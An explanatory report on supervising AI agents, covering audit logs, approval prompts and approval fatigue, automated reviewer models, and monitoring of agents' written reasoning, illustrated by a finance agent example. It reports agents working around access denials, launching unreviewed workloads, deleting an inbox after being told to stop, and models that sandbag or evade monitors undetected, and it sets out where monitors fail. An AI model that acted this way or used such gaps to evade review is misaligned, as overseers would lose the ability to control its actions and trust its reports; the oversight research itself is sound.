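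Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. For example, it didn't know whether anyone carried out the financial trades that some of the calls ordered. It believes that many of the most alarming actions, such as apparent thefts of data, were security tests, so the true share of risky actions could be lower than the sample suggests. But to protect privacy, the study left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so it might have missed a rare and dangerous use.

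Counting calls rather than jobs distorts the results further. A coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times, while an agent that reads one invoice and pays it might count twice. The sample shows what agents use their calls for, but it is little help in estimating how many companies let an agent make payments. It also covers only one provider's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic concludes that developers need better ways to monitor agents after release, including ways to join calls into sessions without invading customers' privacy.

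### How much to keep

The log that would have helped with the missing €4,200 also contains the supplier's bank details, the full text of its email and the manager's instructions. If the agent reads a shared mailbox, the log may also include a colleague's sick note or a customer's complaint about their divorce lawyer. Anyone who breaks into the logging system can read all of this in one place.

Staff also have reason to worry about their employer. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how many approvals each reviewer handles per hour and how long they spend on each, so that companies notice when reviewers are overloaded. A manager could use the same numbers to rank employees by speed, and an employee who expects that will probably approve requests faster. A company can avoid some of this by reporting the figures for a whole team and opening individual records only after an incident.

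A company can keep less content in its log and still detect tampering. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and calculates the chain from digests of that content. If the company later erases the content, the chain remains valid, and the log still records that the agent requested an action and whether the system allowed it. However, someone who has the digest of a short piece of information, such as a bank account number, can try likely numbers until one produces the same digest, unless the software mixed in a secret value before calculating it.

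However, each erasure removes evidence that an investigator might need. If the email were erased, the log would show that the agent changed the supplier's account after reading a message, but not what the message said. A supplier with 30-day payment terms might not complain for five or six weeks, so a company that erased emails from its logs after 30 days would lose the evidence shortly before the complaint arrived.

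Some records are worth keeping longer than others. Records of the tool, arguments, result, permission and approver take up little space and are enough to answer most questions about a payment, so the company could keep them for as long as it keeps its accounts. It could delete the text of routine emails after a few months and keep messages that led to a payment or a change of bank details for longer. Few people need access to any of this text, and the log should also record each time one of them reads it.

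## Human approval of each action

An approval prompt lets a person stop an action, such as a payment, before it happens, whereas a log helps an investigator afterwards. When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness asks the user for permission before running it. If the user refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the agent, which may try something else. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which automatically approves later calls of the same kind.

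*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems that prompt users for approval. In most, users approve single commands or calls, though in some they approve a whole plan or can attach comments to an approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

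### What the person sees

Suppose the finance agent needs the manager's approval for the €4,200 payment to the packaging supplier. A basic prompt might read, "Allow the agent to schedule a payment?" A better one would include the amount and the account number, but neither would show that the agent had taken the account number from an email a minute earlier. The manager would also need to know that the account is new, whether anyone has made the required phone call, and whether the bank could reverse the payment.

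Approval prompts often give programmers little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

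Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much it helps to have better information. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

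Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, decided on 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
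| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the basic one. A hundred decisions at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, so a company couldn't reasonably ask for that much attention at every tool call.

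### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The volunteers in that study had many harmful requests to find. Such requests are much rarer at work, where a person may approve dozens of harmless actions before a dangerous one appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to working conditions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

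The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed.

The testers and auto mode therefore both stopped 137 of the commands, and neither stopped 110. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check on every action. They might have done better if they had seen only the few actions that auto mode flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that.

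People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Placing the command at random points would have helped to separate haste from fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when it appeared.

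### How people answer real prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Nearly all the commands are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests and push back. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another method rather than because it is dangerous.

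Many users have set Claude to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and some of these rules allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that a product shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Someone who accepts an "always allow" rule after forty prompts may also be doing so only out of fatigue.

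People who check an agent's work carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. An accountant who checks every figure in the finished spending report may similarly approve the emails the agent sends along the way without reading them closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

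### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published its experiment to justify a change to its own product. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to be the kind its reviewer catches easily. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

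The testers also had less reason to be careful than people at work. Approving an agent's request to delete something in somebody else's test environment is not obviously a mistake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the results don't show whether someone who missed it would also have missed a second. Sampling error is a much smaller concern, at about two percentage points either way with 1,053 testers.

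Anthropic has data from real projects in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm for all users.

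People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, payments and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing the trip publicly. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions.

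Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third involved overreach. All three differences probably made the prompts easier to judge. The 13.6% is therefore not a general measure of how well people judge an agent's requests, and applying it to a manager who approves four payments a day would be a mistake.

Still, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did to match auto mode, which caught 89%. Even if the true gap between people and auto mode is much smaller, an approval in a log is weak evidence that anyone considered the action, especially if the same person approved 60 others that afternoon.

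The experiment doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

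Researchers who don't sell agents should repeat Anthropic's study with people doing their own work. An employer could let the researchers change the text of an occasional prompt, with employees agreeing beforehand to tests at unannounced times. As in the original, approving a planted request would do nothing. The planted requests could involve payments to unfamiliar accounts or attachments addressed to the wrong customer. The researchers would need to plant several per person at random points over some weeks, publish the wording, and count how often people and the automated reviewer rejected harmless requests. Two hundred people would probably be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 14% from one of 50%.

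### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

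Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when it needs help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, good supervisors should need to intervene less.

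The same figures could also reflect a decline in supervision. Experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and in a fully auto-approved session they don't review any action before the agent takes it. The Decoder stressed that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. They may also give the agent longer tasks. Each turn would then have more opportunities for an interruption, so the interruption rate could rise even if users watched less closely.

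In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught something dangerous. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they weren't more likely to use other safeguards. This is a survey of habits and can't show what individual users do as they gain experience, but it counts against the idea that people generally make up for giving agents more autonomy by taking more care elsewhere.

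To separate the two readings, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and look at what they interrupt:

| Measurement | If supervision is better aimed | If supervision is declining |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 actions in auto-approved sessions, on similar tasks | Steady, or falling only as fast as the agent's errors | Falling faster than the agent's errors |
| Share of harmful actions that users stop in time | Steady or rising | Falling |
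| What users interrupt | Risky actions more often than routine ones | Mostly obvious errors and matters of taste |
| Damage that users discover days later | No more common in auto-approved sessions on similar tasks | More common as users auto-approve more |

The most informative measure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop in time, but calculating it requires someone to identify the harmful actions that users missed. Asking the users wouldn't be enough, because they may not know what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which 36 people supervised a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

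Until such data exist, both readings are plausible, and each is probably true of some users. The August experiment suggests that users who give up step-by-step approval lose less protection than it seems, because approval may offer little protection by the fiftieth prompt.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative, auto mode, as a research preview on March 24. Anthropic made it available to all users on July 10 and the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Users can choose another setting, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

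In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans, extending it beyond programming. The published tests cover only Claude Code. An email to a customer or a change to a supplier's record can do harm without looking like a dangerous command, so the 89% may not apply to work in the other apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

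Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode, and so does Cursor. According to Cursor's *Auto review*, its reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Some of Yan's participants used a version in which a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than those who had to decide on all 18.

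A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, participants approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far, and overall they blocked only about 40% of such actions. An "ask" rule feels cautious but only postpones the decision. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked both attempts to read it without stopping anything the user needed, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

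### Approving plans and serious actions

A plan lets the manager object before the agent has done any work. The finance agent's plan might read, "Match this month's invoices to purchase orders, schedule payments to existing accounts, and set aside any invoice with new bank details." The manager can see that this plan doesn't mention the dispute with the packaging supplier. A prompt to approve one payment gives no sign that the agent was never told about the dispute.

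The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though none of these studies measured whether they catch more dangerous ones. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the harness has to compare later actions with the plan and ask again if the agent departs from it. If the agent decides halfway through to update a supplier's bank details, the manager's approval of the plan shouldn't cover that.

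Checks partway through a long job can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade-off between stopping to check and redoing work after an early error. They had 48 people supervise agents with either a few intermediate checks or a single check at the end. People finished 13.5% faster with intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare intermediate checks with approving every step, but one participant in their preliminary interviews said they would rather do the work themselves than check each step.

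Serious actions need more than a plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends that companies decide explicitly how to oversee money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents asked for a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

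The harness has to enforce the list. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. It could ignore her instructions because no software blocked the deletions.

A list based only on amounts would miss the €4,200 payment. It should also cover payments to new or recently changed accounts, so the harness would have to track which accounts those are.

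Suppose the finance agent makes 600 tool calls a week, of which 15 are on the list. At 33 seconds each, approving all 600 would take five and a half hours, and the manager would probably stop reading long before the end. Approving only the 15 serious ones would take about eight minutes. At five minutes each, they would take an hour and a quarter, and the manager would have time to phone the packaging supplier and ask whether it has changed banks.

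## Automated review of agents by other models

A manager who carefully checks the finance agent's 15 serious actions each week leaves its other 585 tool calls unread. An *automated reviewer*, an AI model or classifier that checks another agent's actions, can read all 600 without losing concentration. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with professional testers. But every reviewer also flags some harmless work, and when harm is rare, nearly all of its alarms may be false.

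### How a review works

The harness usually sends the reviewer the user's instructions, the agent's tool calls and their results. Some reviewers also get the agent's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, which many models produce before they act. If the harness sends the tool calls without the results, the reviewer will see a €4,200 payment to an account ending 7731, but not the email where the agent found the account number.

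The reviewer compares this material with a written description of what to look for. It might return a category, such as "payment to an unconfirmed account", and a grade for how serious the problem seems. The company chooses the grade at which the software reacts. Setting that grade lower catches more harm but raises more false alarms.

The reviewer can block an action beforehand or flag it afterwards. To block a payment, for example, it has to decide within seconds, based only on the steps so far. A reviewer that waits for the session to end can take longer and check everything the agent did, but by then the bank may have sent the money. According to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI requires all internal use of Codex to have a reviewer that can block actions, in addition to the monitoring that raises alerts.

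OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a third arrangement, between these two, in which a monitor follows a long session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it after finding that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. In the finance agent's payment to the packaging supplier, likewise, only the order and timing of the steps looked suspicious.

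Companies usually use the severity grade to decide when to involve a person. Zorz reports that at OpenAI, only the highest grade pages the security team immediately. A finance department might similarly have the software phone someone about a payment to a new account and put a misfiled expense on a weekly list. The grade then matters almost as much as the detection. If the reviewing model flags the payment but grades it as a filing error, a person will only see it on the weekly list, after the money has gone.

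### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind safeguards and sometimes try to change it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. It finishes within 30 minutes of the end of a session and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity grade. Employees review only the cases it flags, which limits how many people read their colleagues' conversations.

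Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest grade, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate grade, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. Assuming 20 million sessions, a low reading of "tens of millions", there was about one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions.

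Most of the problems came from agents trying too hard to finish a task. One agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. An office could cause the same problem by telling an agent to do whatever it takes to clear the invoice backlog by Friday, and a reviewer's alerts would be a good way to discover this.

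OpenAI estimated how much the monitor missed in two ways. It compared the monitor's alerts with the problems employees had reported, and the monitor had flagged all of these and others. It also ran a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and the monitor scored perfectly. Neither result is very strong evidence. Employees report the problems they notice, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find, and OpenAI acknowledged that the sabotage test is easier than real work in several respects. It said it couldn't yet confidently measure the share of problems the monitor misses in ordinary use.

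The monitor covered all but 0.1% of these sessions. On 20 million sessions, that would leave up to 20,000 unread. The unread sessions came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where people may be doing more unusual work, so they weren't a random sample.

Larger gaps lay outside the standard coding tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught this activity if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Zorz describes another gap, in which agents under review launched new workloads that were not reviewed. Two outside testers also found gaps in coverage (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). A company that checks only its reviewer's accuracy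 can easily overlook sessions that are never sent to the reviewer.

OpenAI has since expanded the system. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, partly to extend monitoring. It treats detection as a second layer of defence, behind training models to behave well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the system's stages as of late October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it works, instead of the text it writes. OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current traffic. These checks are a much better basis for estimating how much the system misses than employees'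 reports alone.

OpenAI now reviews customers' agents too. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes a significant amount of computing. A finance agent running on Astra is therefore reviewed by a system that the company using it did not set up. But OpenAI is looking for misbehaviour by its model, and its reviewer cannot detect that the agent broke the company's rule about phoning suppliers unless the agent's instructions mention that rule.

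### A million sessions

Suppose a large company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A model that reviews them flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of the 10,089 flagged sessions are harmful.

The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how rare harm is. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the same reviewer would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. A vendor that tests a reviewer on examples of which half are harmful will see almost no false flags, but a customer who uses it where harm is rare may find that almost all its flags are false.

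People have to read the alarms, and at ten minutes each, 10,089 alarms take about 1,680 hours. If the million sessions are a month's work, that would keep ten or eleven people busy full time. They would see about 111 false alarms for every real one, and people tend to stop paying attention when almost every alarm is false. If they recognised only half of the real cases, the company would catch 45 of the 90 harmful sessions that the reviewing model had flagged.

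A second reviewer can reduce the number of flagged sessions. This might be a more capable model that takes longer and looks up facts the first one didn't have, such as whether anyone recorded a phone call to the supplier. Suppose it recognises 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly passes on 5% of the harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is higher than the first reviewer's 1% because it sees only sessions the first reviewer flagged, which are harder to judge. Models also tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

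The company could also make the first reviewer more sensitive, because people no longer read its alarms directly. In the last column, the first reviewer catches 98% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and the second reviewer is unchanged.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Two reviewers, more sensitive first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions that reach staff | 90 | 81 | 88 |
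| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 19 | 12 |
| Harmless sessions that reach staff | 9,999 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Staff time at ten minutes per alarm | 1,680 hours | 97 hours | 431 hours |

The second stage cuts staff reading time by 94% but misses nine harmful sessions that the first reviewer had found. Making the first stage more sensitive recovers seven of them but requires about 334 more hours of reading, or nearly 48 hours per recovered session. That time would be well spent if a harmful session meant a €200,000 payment to a thief, but not if it meant a rude email. The second reviewer also has to read about 50,000 sessions instead of 10,000, which costs money but takes no staff time.

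AI companies already use this design to detect people misusing a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that needs little compute screens everything and a larger model examines what the probe flags. Because these systems don't look for agents' mistakes, their accuracy doesn't carry over to an office. They do show that the probe works well enough as a first stage for companies to use it on a large scale.

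OpenAI reported 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands, so the rate at that grade was far lower. Its staff could read 1,000 cases in a few weeks. However, a company can always get a manageable number of alerts by raising the alert threshold, and the count alone doesn't show how many harmful sessions fell just below it.

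A small company has less to review and could manage without a second stage. With 10,000 sessions a year, one of them harmful, it would get about 100 alarms, which would take 17 hours to read. But the reviewer may see only false alarms for a whole year before a real one arrives.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

If the reviewer raises no real alarms in November, the agents may have done nothing harmful, or they may have caused a kind of harm that the reviewer doesn't detect. The company's records look the same either way, because neither a harmless session nor a missed one has an alert. OpenAI's finding that no real conversation reached its monitor's highest grade has the same weakness. It is good evidence against scheming only to the extent that the monitor would detect scheming.

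Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is unlikely to uncover missed harm when harm is this rare. In the example with one reviewer, the reviewer passed 989,911 sessions, ten of which were harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Planting cases is much more efficient. The company could insert 50 sessions that it knows to be bad, such as payments to accounts nobody had confirmed, and count how many reach a person with a suitable grade. Counting only what the first reviewer flags could overstate detection, since a later stage may discard some of those flags. If 45 sessions reach a person with a suitable grade, the detection rate is about 90% for cases like these. Even if all 50 do, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94% because the sample is small. A larger problem is that a real failure may not resemble any case the company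 thought to plant.

Real incidents can help test safeguards. When OpenAI paused a long-running model in 2026 because of unwanted behaviour, it rebuilt the safeguards and then replayed situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more, and that it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The set was small, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with such failures in mind, so the replay is better evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems than that the safeguards would catch new ones.

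New kinds of failure often come to light because someone complains. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using a reasoning model to find misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. A user who writes "I never asked you to send that" has identified a failure that may not be on any list of forbidden actions. The finance department could do the same with replies from suppliers. Each confirmed complaint would identify a bad session, and the department could check whether the reviewer had flagged it. If the reviewer had flagged 12 of 20 such sessions, the company would know that the reviewer misses a good deal of the harm that suppliers notice.

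Complaints can't replace planted cases, because some harm produces no complaint. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, on the grounds that each method has limitations.

### Reading the agent's written reasoning

An agent's actions often have several possible explanations. If the finance agent starts a payment to the packaging supplier's new account with no record of a phone call, the reviewer can't tell from that alone whether the agent knew the rule requiring one. But if the agent's written reasoning includes "the phone check would delay the payment, so I'll skip it", the reviewer can flag a deliberate breach, possibly before the payment goes out.

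Several studies have found that seeing an agent's written reasoning helps a reviewer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small open models and found that a reviewer did much worse with the actions alone than with the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman call this difference "uplift" and want developers to publish it for every major model. OpenAI began to do so with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish comparisons, but all three use different tasks and measures, so nobody can tell whose reasoning is the most useful to a reviewer.

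Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model has to need written reasoning for complex work, the text has to be readable, and it has to reflect how the model actually reached its answer. A reviewer then has to catch harm by reading it, and has to catch more than it would from the actions alone. Of these, the third is the hardest to check. They describe three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

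| What goes wrong | How it might look in an office | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes plausible reasons for it | An agent picks the first supplier in the folder and writes about reliable deliveries | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write something in order to work, but the text doesn't describe the work | An agent matches invoices correctly while its text only restates the task | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
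| The wording carries information that a reader wouldn't notice | The order of the words in a list has a meaning for the model | Reword the text without changing its sense, and see whether the answers get worse |

The first of these problems, that the agent's reasoning can mislead the reviewer, is the most likely to cause trouble in ordinary office work because it requires no intention to deceive. Suppose the agent writes, "The supplier's email confirms the new account, so a phone call is unnecessary." A thief could have written the email, but the argument sounds reasonable, and a reviewer that reads it may agree. A reviewer that saw only the actions would have noticed that the account was new and nobody had called. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it, and they recommend including such a case in tests. A cautious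 company could run the reviewer once with the reasoning and once without, and check anything flagged in either run, though it would get more false alarms.

Researchers have also studied whether a model could hide its reasoning on purpose. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues (cited by Davies and Bearman) found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they couldn't do without writing out their reasoning. That was encouraging, since the most dangerous tasks are presumably difficult. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning.

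According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's control over its reasoning "reduces the trustworthiness" of that reasoning as a way to detect misbehaviour. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring a model's reasoning has "no good substitute now."

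Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier model, and Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic's more powerful models have been doing better on its measure of unfaithful reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in its wording, and Astra's worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade detection, which a finance department doesn't do. For now, the department's reviewer model is probably more likely to accept an agent's poor excuse than to miss a deliberate scheme.

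The decline makes one of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, and its other tests support this. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. Comparing flags based on actions alone would help to distinguish better behaviour from less visible misbehaviour.

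Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence if they penalise the model in training for writing down bad intentions. Davies and Bearman, drawing on 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, explain that the model may learn to leave those intentions out and behave just as badly. It is safer to use the reasoning to find problems and then correct their causes.

Most companies that use agents may never see the agents' full reasoning. Developers are reluctant to release it, partly because competitors could train models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. A company's own reviewer may therefore have to work from the agent's actions and results, so the company would benefit from recording those in detail.

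### Forbidden actions and poor judgement

A forbidden action is much easier for a reviewer model to recognise than a poor decision. A rule such as "Never pay a new account without a phone call" specifies what to look for, and the evidence is in the log. A reviewer that compares an agent's claims with its transcript, as FaithDetector does, has a similar advantage because it has both the claims and the transcript.

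One of OpenAI's incidents shows how much an explicit rule helps a reviewer. A researcher told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack. The public project it was working on had its own instructions to post results on the website GitHub, and the model posted them there. A reviewer that had read the researcher's instruction could see at once that the model had broken it. Without that instruction, the reviewer would have had to judge whether the company wanted the discovery to be public, and the session might not have contained enough information to tell.

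Some of the cases that OpenAI's new safeguards missed were closer to poor judgement. In one, several processes on a machine were stuck, and the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran. A permissions check would have passed the command, but an experienced engineer would have stopped only the stuck processes. Similarly, a finance agent might clear an overflowing mailbox by archiving every message older than a week, including an unanswered one from the tax office.

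Business decisions are even harder for a model to review. Suppose the agent pays every invoice on the day it arrives, although the company has 30 days to pay. This breaks no rule and keeps suppliers happy, but the company loses the use of the money for that time and has nothing to withhold if the goods are damaged. Whether this is a mistake depends on the company's cash position, its relations with suppliers and the manager's goals. The reviewer may have none of that information, and no single payment looks wrong.

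It is also hard to measure how well a reviewer spots bad decisions, because estimating a detection rate requires someone to label examples as good or bad. Accountants will agree that a payment to an unconfirmed account broke the rule, but they may disagree about whether to pay a supplier early, and the consequences may take months to appear. The tests that AI companies publish mostly concern sabotage, evasion and broken restrictions, where the labels are clearer. A reviewer that does very well on them may still be no better than chance at spotting a bad deal.

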